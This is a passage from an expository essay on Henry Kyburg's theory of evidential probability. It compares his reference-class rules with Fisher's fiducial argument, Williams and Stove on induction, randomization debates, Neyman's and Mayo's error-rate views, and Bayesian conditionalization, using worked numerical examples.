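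How severe the conflict is depends on the rest of the person's opinions. With a standard smooth prior that fits the two numbers, 16 successes raise the probability of another success only to about .15, so the conflict is as severe as Kyburg says. But the numbers also fit a person who is almost sure that the rate is about .01 and assigns a probability of .00015 to a rate of about .82. Sixteen successes in a row are practically impossible at a rate of .01, so this person becomes almost certain that the rate is about .82, which agrees with the confidence interval. Kyburg's example therefore shows only that unfounded priors can clash with direct inference.

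### Fisher's fiducial argument

Fisher had already tried to get probabilities for unknown quantities without priors, through what he called the fiducial argument. Suppose someone measures a rod with an instrument whose errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation .01, and the reading is 4.30. Whatever the rod's true length, 95% of readings are within .0196 of it, so Fisher would give a probability of .95 to the statement that the length is between 4.28 and 4.32. The same reasoning gives a probability of .84 that the length is below 4.31, and applying it to every possible limit gives a complete probability distribution for the length.

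Usually the standard deviation is also unknown. But if the measurements are normally distributed, the quantity

t = √N (x̄ − μ) / s

has a known distribution whatever the true length μ is. Here N is the number of measurements, x̄ is their mean and s is their standard deviation. Nine measurements with a mean of 4.30 and a standard deviation of .03 give a 95% interval of about [4.277, 4.323].

Kyburg called this the simplest and most elegant form of statistical inference, and his own step has the same structure. Both start from the known behavior of something that links the data to the unknown quantity and end with a probability for that quantity. For the rod, the frequency is exactly .95 at every length, so Kyburg's interval for the probability is the single value .95. For the coin, the frequency varies with the bias, so he has only a lower bound. Fisher restricted his argument to continuous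 measurements, where exact figures are possible, and required a statistic that captures all the relevant information in the data. Kyburg's theory needs only a class of samples with a known minimum frequency.

Fisher also came to require that nobody can recognize a subset of the reference class with a different frequency. This resembles Kyburg's requirement that the sample be a random member. Fisher let the statistician judge what counts as recognizing a subset, whereas Kyburg tried to write rules for it.

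### What defeats the inference

Suppose we learn that the coin came from a box of 1,000 coins, of which 999 are fair and one has a bias of .7, and that people pick each coin equally often. Getting 67 heads is about 295 times as probable with the biased coin as with a fair one. The odds that this is the biased coin are therefore 295 to 999, and the probability that its bias is between .57 and .77 is only about .23. Over 95% of all samples from this box are still representative, but only about 23% of those with 67 heads are. Under Kyburg's Bayesian rule (or, in the late theory, the richness rule), the second figure defeats the first.

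Vague knowledge of the box has less predictable effects. Suppose the box holds only fair coins and coins with a bias of .7, in unknown proportions. Between 96% and 98% of all samples are representative. If we know that at most 5% of the coins are biased, the frequency of representative samples among samples with 67 heads is somewhere in [0, .94]. This conflicts with [.96, .98] and defeats it. If we know only that at most half of the coins are biased, the frequency is in [0, .997], which contains [.96, .98], so the probability stays at [.96, .98]. Knowing less about the box therefore makes a person more confident about the coin, much as demanding more certainty about the subgroup of patients led to a more hopeful answer.

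Critics have said that fiducial and confidence arguments tacitly assume a flat prior, which treats every possible bias as equally likely. A flat prior does give a similar result. After 67 heads, it gives a probability of about .97 that the bias is between .57 and .77. Kyburg replies that the critics confuse knowing that biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with knowing only that this coin's bias is somewhere between 0 and 1. The 95% figure holds for every bias, so it holds for any mixture of biases, flat or not. In his view, only positive knowledge that the prior distribution isn't flat would undermine the inference.

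This is right about the frequency of representative samples before anyone flips the coin. It does not show that the frequency is still appropriate after 67 heads, and in the box of 1,000 coins it isn't. Kyburg argues that we should keep using it when we have no information about the source of the coin, because we then have no better figure.

More data can also defeat the inference, because a larger sample takes precedence over any smaller one that is part of it.

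### Most large subsets resemble the whole

Before Kyburg, Donald Cary Williams used the idea behind this step in *The Ground of Induction* (1947) to answer David Hume's argument that we have no non-circular reason to expect unobserved things to resemble observed ones. Williams drew on Jacob Bernoulli's reasoning, published in 1713. David Stove defended and revised Williams's argument in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986).

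Like Pollock after him, Williams relied on counting subsets, which requires no assumption that draws are independent. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* uses the example of 95 white and 5 black balls. About 92% of the subsets of ten have a share of white balls within .05 of 95%, as do about 97% of the subsets of 30 and 100% of the subsets of 50.

Williams then reversed the relation, reasoning that if most subsets match the population, the population matches most of its subsets. He imagined every possible subset of, say, 1,000 ravens in an enormous barrel, and called this collection the hyper-population. Observing 1,000 ravens is like taking one subset out of the barrel. Most of the subsets match the whole population, so this one probably does too. If 95% of the observed ravens are black, then probably about 95% of all ravens are. Campbell and Franklin (2004) defend the argument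 in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* and emphasize that this reasoning is as direct as predicting that a ball will be red when 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red.

Stove's version has three steps. First, if at least p% of the Fs are G and x is an F, then the probability that x is a G is at least p/100 in relation to those premises. Second, at least 99% of the subsets of 250,000 members have a frequency within .01 of the population's, however large the population is. Third, the probability is therefore at least .99 that a given sample of 250,000 is representative. (The figure of 250,000 is what Chebyshev's inequality requires. A sample of about 16,600 is enough on the more accurate normal approximation.)

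The first step gives a probability relative to two premises, but people always know more than two things. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* gives the counterexample of an urn with 999 white balls and one black ball, which is alone in its own compartment. A person is about to draw from that compartment. Both premises are true, since 99.9% of the balls are white and the ball about to be drawn is in the urn, but it would be absurd for the person to give white a probability of .999. Kyburg's theory handles this case easily, because the balls in that compartment form a smaller class with a conflicting frequency.

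A natural fix is to require that the person be equally likely to draw any ball, but this requirement is ambiguous. Suppose someone has numbered the balls from 1 to 1,000 by lottery. The ball in the compartment is then equally likely to have any number, although it is certain to be black. The same paper proves that the inference works if the numbering lists all the white balls first and the ball to be drawn is equally likely to have any number. But anyone with good reason to believe this already has good reason to give white a probability of .999, so the condition nearly assumes the conclusion.

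Another criticism is that the argument proves too much, because it can support incompatible conclusions from the same sample. Oseroff (2017), in *A Brief Response to Dr Eugene Earnshaw*, attributes this criticism to Patrick Maher, who wrote on Williams's argument in 1996, and to others. The criticism uses predicates like "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it by the end of this year, or if it is blue and nobody does. Suppose people have examined 250,000 of the world's 25 million emeralds and found them all green. All 250,000 are also grue. If the sample is representative with respect to both properties, at least 99% of emeralds are green and at least 99% are grue, so at least 98% are both. But an emerald can be both only if someone examines it by the end of the year, so the two conclusions can't both be true unless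 people examine some 24 million more by then.

Counting subsets gives the same numbers for "green" and "grue", so it can't settle which predicate to use. A defender can say that we know the sample to be unrepresentative with respect to being grue, since a green emerald is grue only because someone has examined it, but a person whose language treated "grue" as basic could say the same about "green". Kyburg can exclude "grue" through his list of permitted predicates, and the inference then depends on that list as well as on the mathematics.

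### Ignorance and randomization

The most common objection to Williams and Stove is that even if most subsets are representative, we may not be likely to observe one that is. Alice Ambrose wrote in 1948 that we would need assurance that any sample is as likely to be drawn as any other. Marcus Giaquinto imagined a case in which many non-black ravens live in remote places and are hard to spot, so a large sample would probably contain too high a proportion of black ones. Indurkhya's *Some remarks on the rationality of induction* (1990) concludes that Stove's proof relies on an unstated assumption about randomness, and that Hume's skepticism survives once the assumption is made explicit.

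Campbell and Franklin reply that it is enough to have no reason to think the sample unrepresentative. Suppose a barrel holds 100 balls, 99 of them red, and a dog picks one out. We should expect a red ball unless we know that someone has trained the dog to avoid red, because otherwise, as far as we know, it could equally well have learned to avoid blue or yellow. Or suppose we always pick ball number 85. The other 99 balls then have no chance of being picked, but a person who knows nothing about the color of number 85 should still be 99% confident that it is red.

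Kyburg holds much the same view, since for him a random member need not come from a random procedure. Levi disagreed. Kyburg reports that Levi wanted to derive probabilities from statistics only for individuals that are random members in a stronger sense, which requires knowing how they were selected. Kyburg replied that this gives up direct inference. Direct inference can use knowledge about selection like any other frequency if that knowledge is statistical, but otherwise the probability no longer comes from frequencies alone.

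Levi's requirement also raises the question of how anyone knows that a selection procedure is fair. We trust a lottery machine because of its past results or because of what physicists have learned about similar machines, and both kinds of knowledge come from samples. If every inference from a sample required a selection procedure already known to be fair, nobody could have learned that the first procedure was fair. This seems a strong argument that some inferences from samples have to start without randomization. It doesn't show that omitting randomization is harmless when it is available.

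People with money at stake tend to want randomization. Suppes (1983), in *Arguments for Randomizing*, says that before betting on a draw from an urn he would insist that the balls be thoroughly mixed, and would want to supervise the mixing himself. Kyburg could explain this without giving up his view, because the bettor knows that people who offer bets on an urn sometimes arrange the balls.

The dispute matters most for experiments. In the 1920s, Fisher recommended that agricultural researchers assign treatments to plots of land at random. Suppose a researcher gives a fertilizer to four of eight plots. There are 70 ways to choose the four. If the researcher chooses by lottery and the fertilizer does nothing, the probability that it goes to the four plots with the highest yields is 1/70. The researcher can calculate this without knowing which plots are more fertile.

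Levi (1982), in *Direct Inference and Randomization*, calls this the "alchemical" use of randomization, because it is supposed to turn systematic errors into random ones. He distinguishes it from the "hygienic" use, which keeps the experimenter's preferences from influencing the result. He argues that one's attitude to the alchemical use should depend on one's view of direct inference. On a view like his own, the lottery supplies a premise that direct inference needs. On Kyburg's view, a researcher who chose the four plots without a lottery can also arrive at 1/70 if they know nothing about how the choice relates to fertility. Kyburg and Teng (2002), in *Randomization and Uncertain Inference*, point out that an experiment without randomization could produce exactly the same data.

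A lottery is not always enough either. Suppose it gives the fertilizer to the four plots beside the river, and the researcher knows that riverside plots usually yield more. The procedure still has the same long-run error rate, which is what matters to a statistician in Neyman's tradition. But for Kyburg, the probability is no longer 1/70, because the assignments that favor the riverside plots form a smaller class in which high yields are more frequent.

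Many Bayesians reach a similar conclusion from the other direction. Dennis Lindley, a leading British Bayesian, argued that randomization has no role in inference once the data are in, and his *The Role of Randomization in Inference* recommends an assignment that is merely haphazard. Seidenfeld, writing with Joseph Kadane in 1990, distinguished between experiments run to learn something and experiments run to convince others. A researcher who trusts her own judgment may learn more by balancing the riverside plots between the two treatments than by drawing lots. Someone else who doesn't trust her judgment has a reason to prefer the lottery, which leaves her no room to favor one treatment.

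Kyburg's theory can also account for much of the value of randomization, because researchers have records of how different ways of gathering samples have turned out. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* mailed ballots and received more than two million replies, which put Franklin Roosevelt's share of the presidential vote at about 43%, but he won more than 60%. Almost every subset of voters that large would have come within .01 of the true figure, so a person who knew only the size of the sample should have trusted it.

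People who remember that poll know of one sample that relied on volunteers to reply, and it was unrepresentative. As with a single failed treatment, one failure in one attempt gives an interval of [0, .975] for how often such samples are representative. This conflicts with Stove's [.99, 1], and the specificity rule favors [0, .975] because volunteer samples are a subclass of samples. Randomized samples have a much better record and are safe from this kind of defeat.

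The same rule makes the inference from an ordinary sample rather fragile. Giaquinto's raven-watchers would lose their conclusion if they knew of one misleading survey that covered only accessible places and of no successful ones. John Norton's material theory of induction would lead us to expect this dependence on particular facts. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* gives Norton's example of bismuth. Chemists can infer the melting point of all bismuth from one sample because they know that bismuth is an element and that most elements are uniform in this respect. Kyburg could treat that knowledge as a frequency among elements, which would support the inference better than any count of subsets. But he would still allow people without such knowledge to rely on the count, and Norton would not.

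## Why a method that rarely errs can support a particular conclusion

Kyburg holds that a person who has seen 67 heads in 100 flips may be 95% sure of an interval for this coin's rate of heads, because intervals built in this way are seldom wrong. He justifies applying the method's reliability to this coin by comparing the inference with deduction. From "all farmers depend on the weather for their livelihood" and "Salvatore is a farmer", we may conclude that Salvatore depends on the weather, because no argument of this form leads from true premises to a false conclusion. In *Historical Background*, the opening chapter of Kyburg and Teng's book, Wheeler gives an example of an inference that can fail: very few American quarters in circulation are silver, so the next quarter someone receives will not be silver. If one quarter in a thousand is silver, drawing this conclusion about every quarter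 would be wrong once in a thousand times. For Kyburg, this low frequency of error supports the conclusion about the next quarter, though less strongly than a zero frequency of error supports the conclusion about Salvatore.

Most objections to Kyburg's argument start from one weak point in the comparison. A rule that never fails also never fails among any subgroup of farmers, such as those over fifty, so nothing more we learn about Salvatore can undermine the conclusion. But a rule that fails for one quarter in a thousand may fail nearly every time for quarters dated before 1965, when the US Mint stopped making them of silver. Someone who sees the date 1962 on the coin should give up the conclusion, even though the rule's overall error rate has not changed. A rule that sometimes fails therefore supports a particular conclusion only relative to a class of uses, and Kyburg needs his rules for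 choosing reference classes to determine which class matters.

Kyburg (2013), in *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions*, a paper from the 1990s, separates two kinds of reasoning that are easily confused. Suppose that 60% of a group of patients carry a virus, and that a test is positive for 90% of carriers and 20% of the others. A patient who tests positive has a probability of .54/.62, or about .87, of carrying the virus. Once the reference class is settled, this is deduction, because the conclusion about the probability is true whenever the premises are. But if a doctor concludes outright that the patient carries the virus, the conclusion can be false even though every premise is true, so the uncertainty is in the step from the premises to the conclusion.

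Kyburg thought that we need both kinds. A theory of the weather may give the probability of rain for each level of air pressure, but a barometer only gives a reading. We have to infer the pressure from the reading before we can use the theory, and that inference occasionally fails. One could instead include the barometer's errors among the premises and calculate the probability of rain directly from the reading. Kyburg showed that this would usually give nearly the same answer, but he thought that people don't reason this way and that the calculations would be laborious.

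Kyburg accused much of the philosophical tradition of trying to turn induction into deduction. Some writers add a general premise, such as the uniformity of nature, so that the conclusion about unobserved things follows deductively. Kyburg objected that "one man's presupposition is another man's fairy tale". He thought Bayesians were also trying to turn induction into deduction. If a Bayesian has a credence of .87 given a test result, nothing that happens later can show that this credence was mistaken, because it concerned only the evidence available at the time. Kyburg concluded that Bayesians achieve validity "at the cost of content".

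This criticism also applies to part of Kyburg's own theory. He treats the probability of a statement relative to a body of knowledge as a logical relation, so later events can't refute it either. His advantage has to come from the frequency statements in the body of knowledge, which can be false, and from his willingness to assert the conclusion.

### Peirce, Neyman, Mayo and Kyburg on error rates

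The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already tied the value of an inference to the method behind it. In *The Probability of Induction* (1878), he argued that someone who reasons from a sample to a population knows only "the degree of trustworthiness of our proceeding", not a probability for the conclusion.

Peirce also saw that this is awkward for a single case. In *The Doctrine of Chances*, from the same year, he imagines a man who must draw one card from either of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and a black one, and the other has 25 black cards and a red one. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery. He should obviously choose the mostly red pack, but he will draw only once, so he can't be aiming at a high rate of success over many draws. Peirce concluded that the choice is rational only if the man cares about the success of everyone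 who will ever face such a choice.

Kyburg doesn't need the man to care about anyone else, because relative to what the man knows, the probability of drawing red from that pack is 25/26 whether he draws once or a thousand times. Peirce could still ask why this number should matter to someone who draws only once, and calling it the probability of his draw doesn't answer that question. The best reply is probably that the man has no reason to regard his draw as an exception. The frequency in the pack is the only relevant fact he has to act on.

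Neyman accepted that error rates belong to methods and drew a stricter conclusion. According to *Confidence as Forecast* (Lee, 2026), he held that once someone has calculated an interval, the unknown quantity either is in it or is not, and no probability strictly between 0 and 1 applies. The statistician should simply state that the quantity is in the interval, as an action taken under a rule and not as an expression of a degree of belief. Someone who follows the rule for 95% intervals will make false statements at most 5% of the time in the long run. This suits an inspector who passes or rejects batches of light bulbs all year and wants to limit mistakes, but it doesn't help a customer decide how confident to be in one batch.

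Deborah Mayo, an American philosopher of statistics, agrees with Neyman that error rates are not probabilities of hypotheses, but she thinks they are still informative about the case at hand. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she argues that data support a claim if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning that the data fit the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. For the coin that landed heads 67 times, one claim is that its bias is above .57. If the bias were only .57, the probability of at most 67 heads would be about .98, so the claim passes with a severity of about .98. The claim that the bias is above .65 passes with a severity of only about .70, so the same 100 flips are a rather poor test of it.

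Mayo and Kyburg disagree most clearly when there is a known base rate. Suppose again that the coin came from the box of 999 fair coins and one biased one. Kyburg then gives a probability of only about .23 to the claim that its bias is between .57 and .77. Colin Howson, a British Bayesian, pressed Mayo with examples of this kind. She replied that the frequency of true hypotheses in some collection does not measure how well a particular hypothesis has been tested, and she called it a fallacy to transfer the frequency to the hypothesis. Kyburg's theory depends on such transfers. He seems to be right about what to believe about the coin, since a person who ignored the box would be wrong about most of the coins that gave 67 heads. Mayo's number is more useful for reporting what the flips alone have established.

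### What a count of models can show

Kyburg makes the comparison with deduction formal. In a valid deductive argument, the conclusion is true in every model in which the premises are true. Kyburg weakens "every" to "almost all". In his theorem for the simplest case, if the premises are only that %(A, B) = [p, q] and that a is a B, then the proportion of the premises' models in which "a is an A" is true lies between p and q.

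The proof takes three steps:

1. Choose a finite domain, and settle which things are As and which are Bs so that between p and q of the Bs are As.
2. The name a can refer to any of the Bs. Between p and q of these choices make "a is an A" true.
3. The same is true of every other way of settling which things are As and Bs, so it is true of all the models taken together.

The nine models for the urn with three chips were a small example of this. Adding an unrelated word, such as "scratched", to the language multiplies the number of models but does not change the proportion. In this respect the count is more stable than the random-worlds method, in which adding the word "improved" changed the degree of belief that a patient was cured.

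Bacchus and Halpern, who had separately developed logics for reasoning about probability, let some models or objects count for more than others. Kyburg answers that any such weights must ultimately come from either someone's opinion or a count of something, and he prefers counting because he wants objectivity. When some objects are more likely to be chosen than others, he counts the choices instead of the objects. Suppose an urn holds two small black balls and one large white ball, and people who reach in take the large ball half of the time. Counting balls gives black a probability of 2/3, although only half of the draws will be black. Counting draws gives 1/2 without any weights, because half of the draws are black and the next draw is one of them.

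In this way, a count can reproduce any weighting that comes from a known frequency, but not one that expresses only someone's opinion, because then there are no draws to count. Relying on counts therefore has much the same effect as Kyburg's ban on unfounded credences. We still have to decide whether to count balls or draws, which is again a question about the reference class.

Taking the count literally would also commit Kyburg to more than he wants. Suppose an urn holds 100 chips, of which between 60 and 70 are black. There are many more ways to color 60 chips black than 70, so if every arrangement counts equally, the next chip is black in about 61.4% of the models, and in larger urns the figure gets closer to 60%. Kyburg reports only [.6, .7]. He can defend this because any weighting of the eleven possible numbers of black chips gives a result in that interval, while 61.4% depends on giving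 every arrangement equal weight. His interval requires only that the name "the next chip" be equally free to refer to any chip in the urn, a much weaker assumption than Bacchus and his colleagues make.

The proportion of models in which a conclusion is true may differ from the proportion of times a person who draws such conclusions is right. If the statistical premise is true, a person who applied the inference once to every B would be right between p and q of the time. But people apply it only to the Bs they come across, and a coin dealer's customer may come across many silver quarters. Kyburg argues in *Evaluating Defaults* that one can read the proportions of models as frequencies in the world and so check whether a rule works. He did not claim, however, that the rule's user is bound to do well. In *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, he wrote that we need grounds for going beyond the data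 without "any guarantee of frequent success".

This concession weakens the slogan that uncertain inferences are justified because they seldom fail. It is still reasonable to expect success in a particular case unless one knows something that distinguishes that case from others. The coin dealer's customer will soon have such knowledge, since a record of frequent failures gives a frequency for a narrower class, and under the specificity rule that frequency replaces the general one.

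### Two readings of an unknown value

James Berger and Robert Wolpert used an example in *The Likelihood Principle* (1984) to show how relying on an overall error rate can go wrong. An instrument always gives a reading exactly one unit above or below the true value, with equal chance and independently each time. Someone takes two readings. If they differ, the person reports the number halfway between them. If they agree, the person subtracts one unit from the shared reading and reports the result.

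Suppose the true value is 6. The four equally likely pairs of readings are:

| Readings | Reported value | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 6 | yes |
| 7 and 5 | 6 | yes |
| 7 and 7 | 6 | yes |
| 5 and 5 | 4 | no |

The procedure is right 75% of the time, whatever the value is. But someone who gets the readings 5 and 7 should be certain that the value is 6, since no other value could have produced them. Someone who gets 7 twice knows only that the value is 6 or 8. The procedure is always right when the readings differ and right half the time when they agree.

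An error rate therefore depends on the class of uses, and Neyman's theory doesn't single out one class. The 75% correctly describes a long run of uses. The objection is stronger against a procedure that ignores the data. Someone could roll a twenty-sided die and report that a rod is a mile long if the die shows 20, and that the rod has some length otherwise. Such reports would be true at least 95% of the time.

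Kyburg's rules handle both cases. Suppose the person knows the following frequencies:

> %(right, pairs of readings) = [.75, .75]
> %(right, pairs that differ) = [1, 1]
> %(right, pairs that agree) = [.5, .5]

The figure for all pairs conflicts with the figure for pairs that differ and with the figure for pairs that agree. Both kinds of pair are subclasses of the class of all pairs, so by the specificity rule the probability is 1 when the readings differ and .5 when they agree. In the rod example, a person who has seen the die knows the frequency of true reports for that roll.

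The class of pairs in which both readings are 7 is narrower still, but it leaves .5 in place if all these pairs come from measurements of the same object. The report of 6 is then right either every time or never, and the person doesn't know which, so the interval for this class is [0, 1]. The strength rule keeps .5 because it lies within that interval. Suppose instead that the person knows the instrument is used on a large stock of objects, in which objects of 8 units are four times as common as objects of 6 units. Each kind is equally likely to produce a pair of 7s when measured, so 6 is right for only one such pair in five. This .2 conflicts with .5 and replaces it.

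Allan Birnbaum's work shows how hard it is to decide where to stop narrowing the reference class without rules like Kyburg's. Many statisticians accept that if a coin toss decides which of two instruments someone uses, only the accuracy of the instrument used matters. In 1962 Birnbaum derived from this and one other widely accepted principle that the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis. Results that the method could have produced but didn't are then irrelevant, and so are error rates. Birnbaum later gave up this conclusion because he thought a good method should seldom report strong evidence against a true hypothesis. Mayo has argued that his derivation fails. Kyburg could accept the judgment about the two instruments without accepting Birnbaum's conclusion, because his rules narrow the class only when a narrower class has a known frequency that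 conflicts with the wider one's.

### Confidence in an interval that someone has already calculated

Recent work has returned to the question that Neyman refused to answer. Lee asks what number statisticians should report if they were scored on predicting whether an interval includes the unknown quantity. On any strictly proper scoring rule, the best constant forecast for a 95% interval is .95. Neyman told statisticians to state that the interval includes the quantity, which amounts to a forecast of 1 and always has a worse expected score. The difference is small on the Brier score, where lower is better (.0475 against .05), but on a logarithmic score a single false statement made with certainty receives an infinite penalty.

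Lee's main theorem allows the forecast to depend on the data. Suppose a feature of the data has a known effect on how often the method succeeds, and this effect is the same whatever the unknown quantity is. The best forecast given that feature is then the success rate among samples that share it. In Berger and Wolpert's procedure, whether the two readings agree is such a feature. Always forecasting 1 gives an average Brier score of .25, and always forecasting .75 gives .1875. Forecasting 1 when the readings differ and .5 when they agree lowers the score to .125.

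The theorem also applies to the "lost submarine", an example that Richard Morey and colleagues published in 2016. A submarine ten metres long is on the sea floor, and two bubbles rise from random points along it. The hatch is in the middle, and it is between the two bubbles half of the time. But if the bubbles are six metres apart, the hatch has to be between them, and if they are one metre apart, it is between them only one time in nine. Lee and Kyburg would both use the rate for the observed distance. Lee's theorem requires an exact rate that does not vary with the unknown quantity, whereas Kyburg can also use a lower bound on the rate, as he does for the coin.

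Lee also presents a shell game in which a player who switches cups wins two times out of three. He argues that a follower of Neyman would have no reason to switch, because the first cup either wins or does not. This seems unfair, since Neyman recommended choosing rules by their long-run success, and switching is the better rule. The scoring argument doesn't refute Neyman either. It shows which forecasts do best on average over many intervals, and he could accept that without agreeing that .95 measures anything about a particular interval. It does make his refusal less attractive for someone who has to produce a number.

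Bickel (2018), in *Coherent frequentism*, uses an example to defend the step from a method's reliability to a single case. If 99.5% of new cars of a certain model have speedometers accurate to within one mile per hour, most drivers of such cars will trust their own, but a driver whose speedometer reads 10 while the car is parked will not. Bickel also notes that people who fully understand Neyman's definition of a confidence interval are still more certain of a 99% interval than of a 50% interval from the same data. He holds that an interval justifies 95% certainty only if odds of 19 to 1 are approximately fair given the available information.

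Bickel does not require statisticians to take account of every subset of samples with a different success rate, because such subsets are extremely common. A result that Robert Buehler and A. P. Feddersen published in 1963 shows that these subsets are a serious matter for Kyburg. If someone takes two measurements with normally distributed errors of unknown size, the interval between the two readings includes the true value exactly half the time. Among pairs of readings whose sum, ignoring its sign, is at most 1.5 times their difference, the interval includes the true value more than 51.8% of the time, whatever the true value and the size of the errors.

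The interval [.5, .5] for all pairs conflicts with [.518, 1] for this class, so Kyburg's specificity rule gives any pair in the class a probability of at least .518. The success rate among the remaining pairs is always below .5 but can be arbitrarily close to it. Their interval therefore extends up to .5 and does not conflict with [.5, .5], so the strength rule keeps .5 for them. A person who follows these rules will give some pairs a probability of .5 and all others a higher one, although the method is right exactly half of the time.

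The problem extends further, because the result does not depend on measuring from zero. Measured from 100.5, the readings 100 and 101 become −.5 and .5, which sum to 0, so this pair belongs to the corresponding class. Every other pair belongs to some class of this kind. Unless the list of permitted predicates excludes these classes, Kyburg's rules give a method that succeeds half the time a probability above .518 of being right about every pair.

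Excluding them would be natural, since nobody would choose 100.5 before seeing the readings. But the rules have to admit "pairs that differ" and exclude "pairs whose sum is at most 1.5 times their difference", though both are simple descriptions of the data. Bickel's policy of ignoring small differences between a class and its subsets is sensible for a practicing statistician, and it would block this result. Kyburg's rules don't include it, because under them any conflict counts, however slight.

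### The purple balls again

These difficulties matter less if the alternative is worse, and Kyburg thought it was. His main complaint was that credences based on no evidence can commit a person to strong opinions about the world. In the example of the purple balls, a person who gave the first ball a probability of .01 of being purple, and the second a probability of .02 if the first was purple, had to be 99% sure that at most 11% would be purple in the long run. Kyburg adds that this person must be practically certain that no more than half will be. His paper gives the probability as .99996, but Chebyshev's inequality gives 1 − (.01/.49)², which is about .9996. The argument only requires the person to give every ball the same probability of being purple and every pair of balls the same probability of both being purple, not to regard every order of draws as equally probable.

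Choosing a number much larger than .02 for the second ball, as a Bayesian would advise, weakens the opinion but leaves it strong. If the probability of purple is .01 for each ball, the expected long-run frequency of purple is .01. A person who gave a probability of more than .02 to a frequency of at least a half would have an expected frequency above .01. So whatever number the person chooses for the second ball, they must be at least 98% sure that fewer than half of the balls will be purple.

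A Bayesian can then say that the probability of .01 never expressed ignorance, since people know that balls come in many colors and can reasonably doubt that an unknown source supplies mostly purple ones. This seems correct, but it helps Kyburg as much as the Bayesian, because the doubt is based on the rough frequency of mostly purple sources among sources of balls.

Bayesians can also point out that the opinion will change with evidence, though it may change slowly. With the standard smooth prior that fits .01 and .02, the person would have to see about 96 purple balls and no others before thinking the next ball as likely as not to be purple. Bayesians could also use a set of priors, as Kyburg allowed in the example of the two urns. But if the set contains every prior, it contains some that stay near .01 after any number of purple balls and others that start near 1. The range of probabilities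 for the next ball then stays at [0, 1] however many balls the person sees. To learn anything, the person has to leave some priors out, and Kyburg would ask on what grounds. His own method can start from no opinion and still reach a narrow interval, which is probably its greatest advantage over methods based on credences.

Bayesians most often answer the charge of subjectivity with de Finetti's convergence theorem and its relatives, which suggest that the starting opinions should not matter much. Suppose that half of the balls drawn so far are purple. One person uses the smooth prior with .01 and .02, and another starts with a flat prior. Their probabilities that the next ball is purple are as follows:

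| Balls drawn | Prior with .01 and .02 | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .01 | .50 |
| 100 | .26 | .50 |
| 1,000 | .46 | .50 |
| 10,000 | .495 | .50 |

The theorem holds for these two people, but they are still far apart after 100 draws. Kyburg objects that he has to agree with his friend on a course of action now and can't wait for enough evidence to bring them together. His counterpart to the theorem is that, for any given amount of evidence, some starting opinions will still be far apart afterwards. This also applies to a single hypothesis. Suppose the evidence is 100 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Someone who starts with a probability of .5 moves to .99, while someone who starts with .0001 moves only to .01. They may also disagree about the factor of 100.

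The theorem also covers only sequences that both people regard as exchangeable, and most scientific disagreements are not about such sequences. It excludes people who regard the trials as independent with a fixed known chance, since they learn nothing about the next trial from earlier ones. Kyburg remarks that many of us are surer that coin tosses are independent than of most other things. A Bayesian has a good answer to this. Someone who thinks the tosses are independent given the coin's bias, but is unsure of the bias, will learn from the tosses. The objection about acting now is harder to answer, although Bayesians can say that people who agree on roughly what is plausible will usually agree after a moderate amount of evidence.

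Howson defended the Bayesian side by arguing that non-Bayesian statisticians rely on personal judgment too. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, had shown in 1962 that in a test of one exact hypothesis against another, choosing the two error rates amounts to choosing a prior probability. Howson added that the choice among confidence intervals is arbitrary. For example, the shortest interval for the side of a square does not in general correspond to the shortest interval for its area.

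This is less of a problem for Kyburg than for Neyman. Each interval is a separate statement, and if both methods succeed at least 95% of the time, he can give both statements a probability of at least .95 without choosing between them. He answers Savage's point with a measurement like that of Fisher's rod, where direct inference gives a probability and nobody has to choose a prior or a pair of error rates. The assumption that the errors are normally distributed could be false, and Kyburg regards the possibility of error as "almost a touchstone of objectivity". He says that a person's prior, by contrast, can't be wrong unless it is incoherent.

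Many Bayesians would say that if the things a person calls 90% probable happen only 60% of the time, something is wrong with that person's credences, even if they are coherent. A Bayesian who says this is judging credences by how often they mislead people, which is the standard Kyburg applies to rules of inference.

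## Changing probabilities on new evidence

Bayesians hold that people should change their probabilities by conditionalization. Kyburg's inference about the coin that landed heads 67 times in 100 doesn't follow this rule. Before the flips, someone knows nothing about the coin, so the probability that its bias is between .57 and .77 is [0, 1]. After the flips it is [.95, 1]. As in the example of the purple balls, a person who conditionalizes from a set of all possible priors stays at [0, 1].

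Conditionalization therefore rules out the inference that Kyburg most wanted to defend. Levi took this as a reason to reject Kyburg's rules for direct inference. An example he published in 1977 shows that the conflict can also arise for people who start out knowing a lot.

### Petersen from Malmö

Ninety percent of Swedes are Protestants. Petersen is a Swede who lives in Malmö, where the rate is .85, .91 or .95, but the person assessing his case doesn't know which. Let h be the statement that Petersen is a Protestant, and let d1, d2 and d3 be the statements that the Malmö rate is .85, .91 and .95. Kyburg's rules give these probabilities for h:

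| What the person learns | Interval for Malmö | Probability of h |
|---|---|---|
| nothing more | [.85, .95] | .9 |
| d1 | [.85, .85] | .85 |
| d2 | [.91, .91] | .91 |
| d3 | [.95, .95] | .95 |
| d1 or d2 | [.85, .91] | .9 |
| d1 or d3 | [.85, .95] | .9 |
| d2 or d3 | [.91, .95] | [.91, .95] |

The three rows with .9 come from the strength rule, which keeps the national rate whenever the interval for Malmö contains it. In the other rows the two rates conflict, so the specificity rule selects the Malmö rate.

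Conditionalization cannot produce these numbers. Suppose the person gives d1, d2 and d3 the probabilities w1, w2 and w3. The probability of h given "d1 or d2" is then (.85w1 + .91w2) / (w1 + w2), which equals .9 only if w2 is five times w1. Similarly, the probability of h given "d1 or d3" is .9 only if w3 equals w1. The weights must therefore be in the ratio 1 : 5 : 1, and before any news the probability of h must be

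(.85 + 5 × .91 + .95) / 7 ≈ .907.

Kyburg's rules give .9. The difference is tiny, but its cause is not specific to this example. Under conditionalization, today's probability is a weighted average of the probabilities that the person might have tomorrow. The strength rule involves no averaging, so it would still give .9 if the lowest possible rate for Malmö were .10 instead of .85.

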